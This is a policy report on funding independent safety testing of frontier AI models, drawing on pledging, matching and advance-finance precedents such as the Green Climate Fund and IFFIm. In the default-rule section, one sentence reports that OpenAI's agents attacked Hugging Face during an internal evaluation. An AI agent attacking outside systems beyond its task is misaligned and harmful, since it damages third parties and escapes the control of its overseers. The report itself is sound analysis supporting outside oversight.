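The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. BetaKit reported that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. The published accounts do not mention any money.

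The British prime minister offered the UK institute's expertise at the meeting, and Japan's prime minister pointed to her country's institute. Neither country is among the six that signed, so the governments that backed the promise of testing are partly relying on evaluators that other governments pay for.

An earlier appeal, which 22 political leaders had endorsed by late September, went further and called for mandatory testing before release. It did not create an agency or a testing regime either (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The nearest thing to new capacity is a renewed partnership in which Britain and Canada will explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. Their joint statement includes no funding figures (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026).

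### Budgets and people

Mint reports that the UK institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. The larger sum would cover 3.6 years at that rate, so it is probably a multi-year allocation that includes the annual budget, and adding the two would count money twice. Both figures come from an opinion column, so anyone who relies on them should first check the science department's accounts. The figure of $10 million a year for the American centre is better supported because both FedScoop and the Associated Press reported it, but a funder should still confirm it in the appropriations act.

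If Anthropic and Accenture spread their $2 billion evenly, they will spend $400 million a year, 40 times the American centre's allocation. METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR is short of talent rather than money. It employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. $71 million would pay 50 people METR's highest advertised salary for almost three years, excluding computing and other costs. METR lists seven risk assessments published between January and late September 2026. A law requiring a thorough assessment of every major new model would soon need several organisations of METR's size.

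### A default rule

A default rule would keep the fixed date and require the developer to either pay for an approved substitute or wait if the evaluator is late. The main argument for this rule is that the developer would no longer gain from the delay.

Suppose that Company D withholds its $3 million and the testing programme is eight weeks late as a result. Without the rule, D saves the $3 million and releases its model untested. With it, D can hire a substitute for, say, $5 million, or lose $2 million in profit for each week it waits, $16 million in all. It would choose the substitute and end up $2 million worse off than if it had paid its contribution. More generally, let *q* be the contribution, *F* the substitute's fee, *n* the number of weeks' delay and *v* the profit lost each week. Withholding does not pay if

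*q* < min(*F*, *n* × *v*).

The fee should therefore be higher than the contribution, and D should still owe the contribution afterwards.

The rule needs two limits. A substitute can make up for missing staff or computing, but if the developer is withholding access to the model, the substitute would lack access too, so waiting should be the only option. The wait also has to cover more than public release. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack.

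Approved substitutes have a voluntary precedent. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI, a data company, as its first outside evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Developers could take tests that Scale and the institute had designed together and decide whether to share the results with the government. The arrangement was meant to spare governments the cost of building all the testing capacity themselves. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale. An authority should therefore review a substitute's independence regularly and be able to withdraw approval.

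Cost is the easiest objection to answer. A $5 million fee could ruin a small laboratory, but a rule can exempt small laboratories by applying only to the largest developers, as the Illinois audit duty does.

The scarcity of auditors is a stronger objection, and a common start date makes it worse. If five developers each need six people for four months and all begin in January, they need 30 specialists at once. If the authority spreads the audits over the year, 12 specialists in two teams are enough. Substitutes will also recruit from the same small pool as the joint programme and may hire the staff it is waiting for. They also need time to prepare, and the funder Open Philanthropy expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder. The authority should therefore approve substitutes at least a year ahead and have them agree on access with each developer before the deadline.

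The hardest objection is that whoever controls the evaluator's budget could misuse it. A government could pay late to burden a developer it dislikes, and a company that helps fund the evaluator could do the same to a rival. If the developer can use a substitute evaluator, it loses only the fee, whereas a plain ban on untested models would let the late payer block a release indefinitely. But a legislature could also cut the evaluator's budget knowing that developers would have to pay instead. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, warned in CNBC's report that evaluators who depend on the laboratories for revenue may start "rubber-stamping" their work.

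To reduce these risks, the authority, rather than the developer, should choose the substitute from the approved list and pass on the developer's fee. If the original evaluator was late because another contributor had not paid, the developer should get its fee back from that contributor's overdue money. This refund works only if the contributor has signed a contribution agreement.

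## Conditional pledges, thresholds and matching money

A contributor that fears paying for a programme alone can make its payment depend on what others give. With a threshold pledge, it owes its money only if total contributions reach a stated sum. With a matching pledge, it adds a fixed amount for every dollar that others give, usually up to a limit. Both pledges determine what the contributor owes, whereas a gate only determines when a manager may start spending.

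### The threshold game

Economists study threshold pledges with a simple game. A project costs *T*. Each contributor *i* values it at *v<sub>i</sub>* in money and offers a contribution. If the offers add up to at least *T*, the contributors pay and the project goes ahead; otherwise, the organiser refunds everything. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, used a streetlight as their example and assumed that everyone knows how much everyone else values it.

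An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if no contributor would gain by changing only its own offer. Full funding is stable when the offers add up to exactly *T* and nobody offers more than the project is worth to them. Anyone who offered less would lose the project, and anyone who offered more would pay extra for the same thing. Failure is also stable if, for every contributor,

*T* − (the offers of all the others) ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*,

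because nobody then gains by filling the gap alone.

In the earlier example of two funders who each value a $10 million testing facility at $7 million, offers of $5 million each are stable. Two offers of nothing are also stable, because neither funder would pay the whole $10 million alone.

The refund makes an offer much safer, although this second outcome is still possible. Without a refund, a funder that pays $5 million gains $2 million if the other funder also pays and loses $5 million if it doesn't, so it should pay only if it thinks the other is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to pay. With a refund, it loses nothing if the other doesn't pay, so even a small chance that the other will pay is reason enough to offer.

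Bagnoli and Lipman argue that, with a refund, sensible contributors will not end up offering nothing. In the example, neither funder has reason to offer more than $7 million, so an offer below $3 million can never be enough to fund the project. Offering slightly more than $3 million costs a funder nothing if the project does not go ahead, and much less than the project is worth to them if it does. Once both funders see this, each can count on at least $3 million from the other and gains by covering the rest.

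This reasoning holds only if each funder knows what the facility is worth to the other. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that without this knowledge, people may offer too little and risk losing the project. The funders must also agree on a split. Any division in which each pays between $3 million and $7 million is stable, so each has an incentive to hold out for the smaller share. An organiser can reduce this haggling by proposing each contributor's share before anyone makes an offer.

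A programme with several stages needs a separate threshold for each. Bagnoli and Lipman show why with an example in which two people can buy up to two streetlights. Each person values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so both lights are worth buying. But if the two people collect the whole 2.3 in a single round, at least one of them pays 1.15 or more. That person can cut their offer by 1 and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7, because the remaining 1.3 still pays for the first. In Bagnoli and Lipman's solution, the contributors pay for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round fails. A testing programme could likewise collect pledges for its core before it asks for pledges for the second stage.

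### A bonus if the target is missed

Under an ordinary assurance contract, nobody pays for a project that does not go ahead. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes that the organiser also pay contributors a bonus if the project fails. The organiser offers the same contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, the organiser pays each of those who did a bonus *F*. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays *S* and the organiser provides something worth *V* to everyone.

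If everyone has to accept for the project to go ahead (*K* = *N*) and *S* is less than *V*, accepting is each contributor's best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. If someone else refuses, a contributor who accepted collects the bonus. If all the others accept, refusing would lose the contributor a project worth more than it costs. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the contributor would pay $80 for something worth $100. If everyone sees this, they all accept and the organiser never has to pay the bonus, so a small one is enough.

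The bonus gets expensive when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the project. Tabarrok gives an example that ignores the project's cost and has many contributors, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The organiser's most profitable contract then succeeds only half the time and needs a bonus about as large as the price. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who value a project above some minimum.

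Laboratory results are more encouraging. According to Cato Unbound, Cason and Zubrickas tested dominant assurance contracts in 2017 and found that they led to more public goods. Tabarrok has since run experiments with both researchers, and he reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the refund bonuses work. Tabarrok invented the mechanism, so independent tests would be more convincing.

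A new AI programme has no money for bonuses, so a foundation would have to guarantee them. If five contributors were each asked for $5 million and only four signed, a bonus of 2% of each signed pledge would cost $400,000. Some governments may be unable to accept the bonus, and a company that expected another party to refuse could sign just to collect it.

A more modest version would refund each contributor's legal costs if the target is missed. Tabarrok points out that when agreeing costs even a little, a party that expects the others to refuse may refuse too to avoid the cost, which gives the others a reason to refuse. Refunding the costs removes that reason at little expense.

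### Why unanimity is fragile

If each of five contributors signs by the deadline with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the probability that all five sign is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. If four signatures are enough, the probability of getting enough rises to 0.8<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2, or 74%. A manager who hears five promises that are each "80% certain" may therefore badly overestimate the chance of getting them all.

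Independence is a poor assumption, however, because contributors face the same recessions and read the same news, and some wait to see what others do before deciding. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a good year, in which each contributor signs with probability 0.95, and a 25% chance of a bad year, in which each signs with probability 0.35. Each contributor's overall chance of signing is still 80%.

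| Signatures required | Independent decisions | Good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 58% |
| At least four | 74% | 75% |
| At least three | 94% | 81% |

When contributors tend to make the same decision, unanimity is more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but so is failure to reach a low threshold. If only three signatures are required, that calculation gives a 6% risk of failure, whereas the risk in this example is 19%.

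A four-of-five rule may also make each party less likely to sign, since each may hope that the other four will. Still, if the parties decide independently, each one's chance of signing would have to fall from 80% to just under 60% before the rule did no better than requiring all five signatures with the chance still at 80%.

Thresholds often refer to money rather than signatures, which can give large contributors an unintended veto. The contributors in the testing programme pledge $12 million (A), $8 million (B), $10 million (C), $3 million (D) and $4 million (E) a year in cash. A threshold of 80% of the total, or $29.6 million, differs from requiring four of the five contributors, because the programme cannot reach it unless A, B and C all contribute. The chance of success is therefore 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%. With a threshold of $25 million, the programme can lose any one contributor and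 still go ahead, and the chance is 80%.

### The Green Climate Fund's start-up rule

In its first pledging round, the Green Climate Fund could not commit money to projects until donors had signed contribution agreements for half of the pledges made by the end of a pledging conference in Berlin. The Green Climate Fund (2014) dates this policy to October 17, 2014, shortly before the conference, and Forest Trends' *Countries Lag In Signing Green Climate Fund Contribution Agreements* gives the deadline for signing as April 30, 2015. The rule did not entitle donors to a refund, so those that had signed still owed their money if the others did not sign.

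Pledges to the Green Climate Fund came to $9.35 billion, and the fund needed signatures for half of that, about $4.7 billion, before it could start. On the day of the deadline it had $4.0 billion, or 42.5% (Green Climate Fund, 2015). Japan signed for $1.5 billion on May 21, which brought the total to $5.47 billion, or 58.5%, according to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF reaches effectiveness, can begin allocating resources ahead of Paris Climate Conference* (2015). The fund could then start, three weeks late but in time to prepare its first projects for a board meeting in November.

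A threshold of one half was much stricter than it sounds, because the United States had pledged $3 billion, almost a third of the total, and could not sign soon. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Making the Green Climate Fund "effective" soon* (2015) explains that the Obama administration had requested no money for the current budget year and only $500 million for the next. Without the United States, the other donors had to sign for the equivalent of 74% of their Berlin pledges. Without Japan as well, the figure would have been 96%.

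There is little evidence on whether the deadline made donors sign faster. The fund wanted all donors to sign within a year of pledging, and they had signed for over two-fifths of the Berlin total in about five months. Japan had another reason to sign in May, since it was hosting a summit of Pacific island leaders that week, and one of its ambassadors welcomed the timing.

Because of the rule, Switzerland signed for only $30 million of its $100 million pledge and intended to sign for the rest once the fund had passed the threshold. The remaining $70 million was only a tenth of the gap on April 30, so it wasn't decisive, but the fund could not have started if a few larger donors had done the same.

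The American and Japanese pledges also depended on other donors. The White House's *United States and Japan Announce $4.5 Billion in Pledges* (2014) describes them as subject to domestic procedures and "based on strong contributions from other donors". It does not define "strong", so the fund could not show that it had met this condition.

The fund's staff later favoured a lower threshold. In a draft, the Green Climate Fund (2019) listed three options for the next round (no threshold, 25% or 50%) and recommended 25% so that the fund could start early. The Green Climate Fund's (2023) draft policy for the second replenishment also set 25%. Agreements counted towards the threshold only if all parties had signed them, the payment schedule was fixed, and no conditions or approvals were outstanding. The board plans to finish considering the policy for the third replenishment by its first meeting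 of 2027, according to Third World Network.

Even a strict count of signed agreements is a poor guide to later payments. The United Kingdom had already signed an agreement for its pledge when it halved the pledge in May 2026, and GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026) reports that it decided to have the agreement amended. GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) calls this unprecedented in the fund's history. The next section covers whether a programme can enforce a signed agreement.

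Published totals can also leave out a broken pledge. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) shows that donors have confirmed $9.31 billion of the $9.32 billion announced in the first round, or 99.9%. In 2015, however, the announced total was $10.2 billion. The $1 billion that the United States cancelled probably explains most of the drop. Adding it back to the announced total lowers the confirmed share to about 90%.

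### Matching money for a nuclear fuel bank

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million, financed by the investor Warren Buffett, to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) create its own reserve of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most power reactors. A country that lost its usual supplier could buy from the reserve, so it would have less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also produce material for weapons.

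The offer depended on the IAEA receiving another $100 million and taking the steps needed to approve the reserve, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank*. NucNet's *UAE Pledges USD 10 Million For International Fuel Bank Initiative* adds that governments could give uranium of the same value instead of cash. Governments originally had until September 2008, but the deadline was extended by a year.

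| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | NTI offers $50m |
| December 2007 | The United States allocates $50m |
| September 2008 | The original deadline passes, after the extension to September 2009 |
| December 2008 | The European Union decides to give €25m; Norway ($5m) and the United Arab Emirates ($10m) have already pledged |
| 2009 | Kuwait commits $10m and completes the match |
| 2010 | The IAEA board approves the fuel bank |
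| 2015 | Kazakhstan signs an agreement to host it |
| 2019 | The first uranium arrives |

Kuwait's contribution brought the total to about $157 million, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI/IAEA Fuel Bank Hits $100 Million Milestone*. The other governments had committed about $97 million, so Kuwait's $10 million closed a gap of about $3 million and met the financial condition on NTI's $50 million. A late contribution can hardly achieve more for its size, and the organiser of a match should tell potential donors when the total is that close to the threshold.

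The agency got the match within three years. The precise terms probably helped, since any government could see how much was still needed and by when. The condition's own effect on contributions is harder to judge, because the United States provided almost half of the match and might have contributed anyway, having its own reasons to limit the spread of enrichment plants.

The terms were less clear about what counted towards the $100 million. The US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2008), described the grant as conditional on receipt of matching money, while NTI considered the condition met when Kuwait committed its share. If one of the governments had then failed to pay, the parties could have disagreed about whether NTI still owed its $50 million. A contribution agreement should state whether a contribution counts when it is pledged, signed or paid.

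After the match, money was no longer the main obstacle, but the agency still needed its board's approval, a site and a host agreement. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 32* covered Kazakhstan's signing of the host agreement. A joint testing programme could end up in a similar position if it met its fundraising threshold before it had agreed on access to any company's models.

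### The American cap at the Global Fund

A US law of 2003 capped American contributions to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria at 33% of the money the fund received from all sources. Congress renewed the cap in 2008, 2013 and 2018. Other donors therefore had to give about two dollars for each American dollar. In fiscal 2004 they gave too little, so the United States held back about $88 million and carried it over to the following year.

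Under a cap of this kind, narrowly missing a target doesn't cause the whole programme to fail, and the other donors have a steady reason to pay more. If they add $100 million, the United States may add up to $49 million, though Congress can always vote less. The cap also makes shortfalls larger, because it falls when the other donors give less.

Suppose Government A caps its share of the testing programme's funding at 33%. Its $12 million of the $37 million total is just below the limit. If Company C then withdraws its $10 million, the other three contributors pay $15 million, and A may give only $7.4 million. The programme loses $14.6 million instead of $10 million. A manager who accepts such a cap should plan for both losses at once.

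The cap lets a large contributor tell its own legislature that others are paying their share, a political advantage that is hard to quantify. It would also limit how much AI evaluators depend on any one payer, which matters when that payer develops the models they test.

### Who should announce first

A contributor can also encourage others by giving first, without conditions. Theory gives reasons to expect this both to work and to backfire. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) studies contributors who give in turn. When a project can be any size, the first contributor can give little and leave the rest to those who follow, so the total is no higher than if everyone gave at the same time.

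When a project has a funding threshold, a large enough lead gift means that all the other funders offering nothing is no longer a stable outcome. If someone has already paid more than $3 million towards the $10 million facility, the rest costs less than $7 million, and a funder who values the facility at $7 million would gain by covering it alone. More generally, a lead gift has this effect if it is larger than the threshold, *T*, minus the highest value that any remaining contributor places on the project.

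For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), John List and David Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households to raise money for computers at a university in Florida. They told some households that the campaign already had 10% of the cost, and others that it had 33% or 67%. Raising the announced share from 10% to 67% increased contributions almost sixfold. Promising to refund the money if the campaign missed its target increased them by about 20%.

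The evidence on matching is mixed. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors of an American non-profit. Offering to match their gifts raised revenue per letter by 19%, but a three-to-one match worked no better than a one-to-one match. In *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found that the Bavarian State Opera's audience gave more of their own money when a letter only announced a large lead gift than when it offered to use that gift for matching.

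The opera experiment supports simply paying and announcing a lead gift, rather than offering a match, when the other donors are households. This may not apply to governments, because the people who received the letters were deciding on small sums of their own money and didn't need a vote in parliament. A finance ministry may well find a match more persuasive than a lead gift, because an official can point to the outside money the country would lose by refusing. There are too few cases of government matching to settle the question.

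Contributors to a joint AI programme should probably announce their pledges in order of certainty, starting with the most certain. Foundation E has already set its money aside, so it can pay first and show that the programme is real. If Government A announced first and its parliament then rejected the funding, the other contributors would learn that the largest pledge was worth nothing, which could do more harm than having no lead gift at all.

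### When everyone waits for everyone else

The main criticism of conditional pledges is that they give every contributor a respectable reason to delay payment. Admati and Perry's theory shows that contributors may wait even without formal conditions, and a condition can make that waiting official policy, as it openly did for Switzerland. A less willing donor could choose a condition it expects others to miss, and take credit for a pledge it expects never to pay.

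Some of the waiting happens because contributors make their signatures conditional rather than their payments. If they all sign agreements that take effect together once the total reaches the threshold, nobody has to commit first. This works only if those agreements count towards the threshold. Under the Green Climate Fund's 2023 draft, an agreement with an outstanding condition does not count. If every donor had made its agreement conditional on the fund reaching its threshold, the fund could never have reached it, even if they had all signed.

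A deadline helps only if donors lose something by missing it. The Green Climate Fund's donors missed theirs by three weeks, and none of them lost anything. NTI kept its offer open for another year, which was sensible because it wanted the fuel bank more than it wanted to enforce the deadline. But donors who expect an extension have little reason to hurry. A matching donor could instead reduce its offer by, say, a tenth for each quarter of delay. It is more likely to carry out that threat than to abandon the whole project.

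Partial thresholds reduce the number of parties that can delay the others, but the sum must still be enough to pay for a useful piece of work. With $10 million a year, the testing programme would have an incomplete team, and its contributors would still be arguing about who should pay the rest.

The best protection is for some contributors to fund a core unconditionally. In the example, B, D and E would pay their $15 million regardless of the others. A and C would sign threshold pledges for the second stage, and each would owe its share once both had the necessary approvals. If A's parliament had not voted by June 30, C could withdraw or fund a smaller project.

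With a threshold pledge, C keeps its $10 million until A is ready, so the manager loses the reserve that the core had under the gated plan. B, D and E may object that they carry all the risk while A and C negotiate. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as the right to decide how the programme spends C's money if A never pays.

The manager should also record each conditional pledge on its own line in the ledger, with the condition, the sum still needed to meet it and the date the pledge lapses. Counting the money as late before other contributors have met the condition would be unfair, and including it in the headline total as if it were firm would mislead readers.

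## Binding agreements, advance finance and reserves

Once nothing stands in the way of a pledge, the programme still has to collect the money, and its chances of doing so depend partly on the document the contributor signed. If that document makes it hard for the contributor to withhold payment, the programme can hire staff or award grants before the cash arrives. If contributors will sign only weaker documents, the programme can borrow or build a reserve to get through a late payment, but both cost money.

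### Five ways to secure a pledge

The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What the contributor gives up | What the programme may spend against it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution agreement | The freedom to drop the pledge without breaking its word | Only what it could afford to lose, until the cash arrives | The contributor amends the agreement or does not pay |
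| Promissory note payable on demand (a signed promise to pay a fixed sum when the holder asks) | Control over the timing | Grants up to the value of the note, if the fund's rules allow it | The issuer refuses to pay or goes bankrupt |
| Escrow (a third party holds the cash until the parties meet a condition) | The use of the cash | Contracts that start once the cash is released | Nobody meets the condition, or the parties dispute whether they have |
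| Guarantee (a third party promises to pay if the contributor does not) | A fee, and usually a debt to the guarantor after a default | The guaranteed sum, with a short loan until the guarantor pays | The guarantor contests the claim, or the guarantee expires first |
| Endowment (capital that the programme invests) | The capital, permanently | The yearly return | Investments lose value, or the permitted purpose goes out of date |

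A programme can rarely force a contributor to honour a contribution agreement. English courts generally don't enforce a promise to give unless the giver receives something in return or signs a formal deed. American courts are readier to hold donors to charitable pledges, especially if the charity has acted on them. Governments are harder to sue, because they have immunity from many claims in foreign courts and often make payment subject to their legislature's approval. A programme also has a strong reason not to sue a contributor whose money it wants next year. When the United Kingdom halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund after signing an agreement to pay it, it decided to have the agreement amended.

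An agreement can still make late payment expensive. If Government A in the five-contributor example owed 5% annual interest on overdue sums, paying its $12 million one year late would cost it an extra $600,000. Many governments would refuse such a clause, but a company might accept it.

Governments have long used promissory notes to pay into funds that the World Bank administers. The government keeps its cash until the fund needs it, and the fund has a firmer claim than it would under an agreement with a payment schedule. In practice, the two sides often agree when the fund may cash the note, so even a note payable on demand may not be cashable at any time. A treasury usually needs authority to spend before it can issue a note, so notes don't solve the problem of a missing appropriation.

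Escrow suits a contributor that has the cash but is waiting for someone else. Company C could put its $10 million in escrow, with instructions to release it when A's parliament votes and to return it on June 30 if there has been no vote. A's finance ministry would then see that the money exists. The programme could not use the money as a reserve in the meantime, but C could not spend it on something else either.

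A guarantee can be stronger or weaker than escrow, depending on who gives it. A parent company's guarantee of its subsidiary's pledge is of little use if the two go bankrupt together. A foundation could be a better guarantor. If it guaranteed A's $12 million and A had an 80% chance of paying, the foundation's expected cost would be $2.4 million, though it would have to keep the full $12 million available. The guarantee should set a date after which an unpaid pledge counts as a default, because otherwise it may not cover a contributor that keeps postponing payment.

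An endowment removes the risk of late payment once it is funded, but it needs far more money. Covering the $15 million core each year would take $300 million at an annual return of 5%, or $375 million at 4%. The five contributors have together pledged only $185 million in cash over five years.

Fewer contributors will sign a more binding agreement, because it requires them to give up more. This is consistent with Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's finding that many donors prefer flexibility. A manager with limited bargaining power should use it to get binding agreements for the contributions that fund the programme's core, and accept ordinary agreements for the rest.

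### How the immunisation facility borrows against pledges

If pledges are firm enough, investors will lend against them. This is advance finance: borrowing against binding future contributions in order to spend the money earlier. The best-known example is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which has raised money since 2006 for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries. IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for 2025 sets out how it works:

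1. A government signs an irrevocable, legally binding agreement to make payments over several years. Gavi assigns the pledge to IFFIm. Eleven governments had signed such agreements by the end of 2025, including Australia, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom.
2. The World Bank, which IFFIm pays to manage its treasury, works out the present value of the pledges (what the future payments are worth today) and monitors how much IFFIm can borrow against them.
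3. IFFIm sells bonds to investors. It uses swaps, contracts that exchange one stream of payments for another, to protect itself against changes in exchange rates and interest rates.
4. Gavi asks for money when it needs it, and IFFIm pays once its board has approved the request.
5. As the governments' instalments arrive, IFFIm uses them to pay interest and repay the bonds.

By the end of 2025, IFFIm had received $6 billion from the governments and passed on $6.6 billion to Gavi. It valued the governments' remaining instalments at about $2.1 billion, and its bonds had raised $10.3 billion. Adding the government payments, remaining instalments and bond proceeds together would greatly overstate IFFIm's funding for vaccination, because the governments' payments go towards repaying the bonds and new bonds partly replace old ones.

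The cash flows for 2025 show how this works in a mature facility.

| Money in | $ million | Money out | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bonds | 655 | Bonds repaid | 869 |
| Governments' instalments | 516 | Grants to Gavi | 440 |
| Swap receipts | 174 | Interest on bonds | 89 |
| Investment income | 84 | Other operating costs | 5 |
| Total | 1,429 | Total | 1,403 |

The governments' $516 million nearly covered Gavi's grants, the interest and the operating costs, which totalled $534 million. IFFIm therefore needed the new bonds mainly to replace old ones. It had brought most of the spending forward in earlier years.

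IFFIm has borrowed almost as cheaply as its donor governments. On average, its bonds have cost 0.36 percentage points more than the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for very short dollar loans, while the governments' own borrowing cost 0.26 points more over the same period. On the $2.8 billion that IFFIm owed at the end of 2025, the difference comes to about $2.8 million a year. Governments could save that by borrowing the money themselves and paying Gavi at once. They probably accept the extra cost because a pledge in instalments is easier to fit into yearly budgets.

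IFFIm may not borrow against the full value of its pledges. At the end of 2025 the limit was 76.2% of their present value, and its debt, net of cash and investments, was 60.3%. The limit exists because the pledges still have one condition, which lets governments reduce their payments if countries that Gavi supports fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund. None of the countries concerned was that far behind in 2025, so the governments did not reduce any payments.

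IFFIm still needs a reserve with advance finance. It must hold enough cash to cover the next twelve months of debt payments. These came to $1.1 billion, and it held $1.5 billion, more than half of its total debt.

Some governments have paid IFFIm late, but IFFIm describes the delays as administrative and too small to matter. This is a much better record than the Green Climate Fund's, and the binding agreements probably explain part of the difference. A government that cut its payments would also upset IFFIm's bondholders, who may well hold that government's own bonds. But governments choose whether to sign up, and those willing to bind themselves for years might have paid anyway.

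Gavi gets money early through IFFIm, but it accepts the risk of delays in return. IFFIm can postpone grants to Gavi if it needs the cash for other obligations, such as paying bondholders. A testing programme financed this way would face the same risk, and might be unable to pay salaries on time even if contributors had paid.

IFFIm also has to wait until a pledge is binding. At a summit in June 2025, donors committed another $767 million to it over several years, but its 2025 accounts recognise no new pledges because it records a contribution only when Gavi assigns the pledge to it.

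### What an AI evaluation fund would lack

IFFIm can borrow cheaply because investors trust the governments behind it, and its credit rating follows theirs. Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation* (2025) gave it AA-, the fourth-highest grade, with a negative outlook. In the five-contributor example, only two contributors are governments. A's parliament has not voted, and B's money is in this year's budget but not necessarily in next year's. A lender would base what it charges mainly on the weaker promises.

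The fund would also be too small for the bond market. IFFIm's smallest issue in 2025 was the $250 million it added to an existing bond in April, while the testing programme expects $185 million in cash over five years. IFFIm has no employees, yet its fees for treasury management, lawyers, auditors and support came to about $6 million in 2025. That was 1.4% of its grants to Gavi but would be 16% of the programme's yearly cash budget. A smaller fund would pay less, but its legal and audit fees would not fall in proportion to its size.

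IFFIm's donors had been paying instalments for almost 20 years, and investors knew that another $2.1 billion was due. Company C can leave at the end of any year, so nobody would lend for five years against its pledge.

Even if an AI fund had such backers, it would gain less from spending early than a vaccine fund does. Vaccinating a child now rather than in five years gives the child five more years of protection, and nobody has to buy the vaccine again. An AI safety programme, by contrast, has to pay evaluators every year, and their tests go out of date. If it spent its year 4 money in year 1, it would have to lay off staff in year 4. Borrowing makes more sense for a one-off cost such as a secure building, which the programme would use throughout.

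### A loan or a reserve

A joint AI programme is more likely to need a loan to cover one late instalment. Suppose A's $12 million for year 1 has not arrived. Borrowing it for a year at 5% would cost $0.6 million. The programme could instead draw on a $12 million reserve, but it would have to raise that money first.

| What happens | With a $12 million loan at 5% | With a $12 million reserve |
|---|---|---|
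| Before any payment is late | The programme needs a willing lender | Contributors must already have given the $12 million |
| A pays a year late | The programme repays the loan and loses $0.6 million | A's payment refills the reserve |
| A never pays the money for year 1 | The programme owes $12.6 million and has no income to match | The reserve is empty, but the programme owes nothing |

If the late payment never arrives, the programme has to repay the loan from other contributions. If A pays its contribution for year 2 but not the one for year 1, the programme receives $37 million in year 2 and owes the lender $12.6 million. After it repays the lender and pays for the core, it has $9.4 million left for a second stage that costs $22 million. It has to stop all the grants and cut $2.6 million from the specialist teams it hired with the borrowed money.

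If A pays nothing in year 2 either, even the core is at risk. The other four contributors provide $25 million, which leaves $12.4 million after the loan is repaid, $2.6 million less than the core costs. Without the loan, which paid for optional work, the programme could have funded the core in both years with money to spare.

Whether to borrow therefore depends on how likely the money is to arrive at all. Let *g* be the gain from doing the work a year earlier, *i* the interest, *d* the damage from the cuts needed to repay the loan if the contributor never pays, and *p* the probability that it does pay. Borrowing is worthwhile if

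*g* > *i* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Suppose the manager values running the tests earlier at $3 million and estimates that a failure by A to pay would cause $8 million in damage. With interest of $0.6 million, borrowing makes sense only if A is more than 70% likely to pay. A signed agreement and a completed vote would justify that confidence, but a minister's announcement would not.

A lender that takes on the risk of A not paying will charge for it. If A's payment is the lender's only source of repayment, and it wants to earn 5% on average, it must charge interest of 1.05/*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that A pays. At a 90% chance, the rate is about 17%, or $2 million on this loan. At 80%, it is 31%, or $3.75 million. The price of $0.6 million is realistic only if the contribution is almost certain to arrive or the programme has other income to repay the loan.

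Holding a reserve costs little because the money can be invested. The portfolio that the World Bank manages for IFFIm earned 4.73% in 2025. At that rate, $12 million would earn about $570,000 a year, almost as much as the loan would cost. The main drawback is that the programme has to postpone work to build the reserve. It could run its specialist teams for a year with $12 million, and would need more than three years to save that much by setting aside a tenth of its $37 million budget each year.

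A smaller reserve of three months' core costs, or $3.75 million, is therefore a better first target. The programme could nearly raise this in its first full year by setting aside a tenth of its budget. The reserve would keep the core running through most administrative delays. For a longer delay, the manager could borrow against a contribution that the donor has signed and its legislature has approved. If neither has happened, following the order of cuts is safer than borrowing.

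Another contributor may be able to bridge the gap more cheaply by paying early. Foundation E has already set its money aside, so in year 1 it could pay its $4 million contributions for years 2, 3 and 4, covering A's missing $12 million without interest. But the core would then be $4 million short in each of those years unless A's late money arrived.

Readers of the accounts should not mistake an early payment on an existing pledge for new money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes two large examples from Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the financing that Anthropic could still request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion, which counted towards an earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic got the cash sooner and no longer had to meet the conditions for it, but the total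 on offer from the two companies did not grow.

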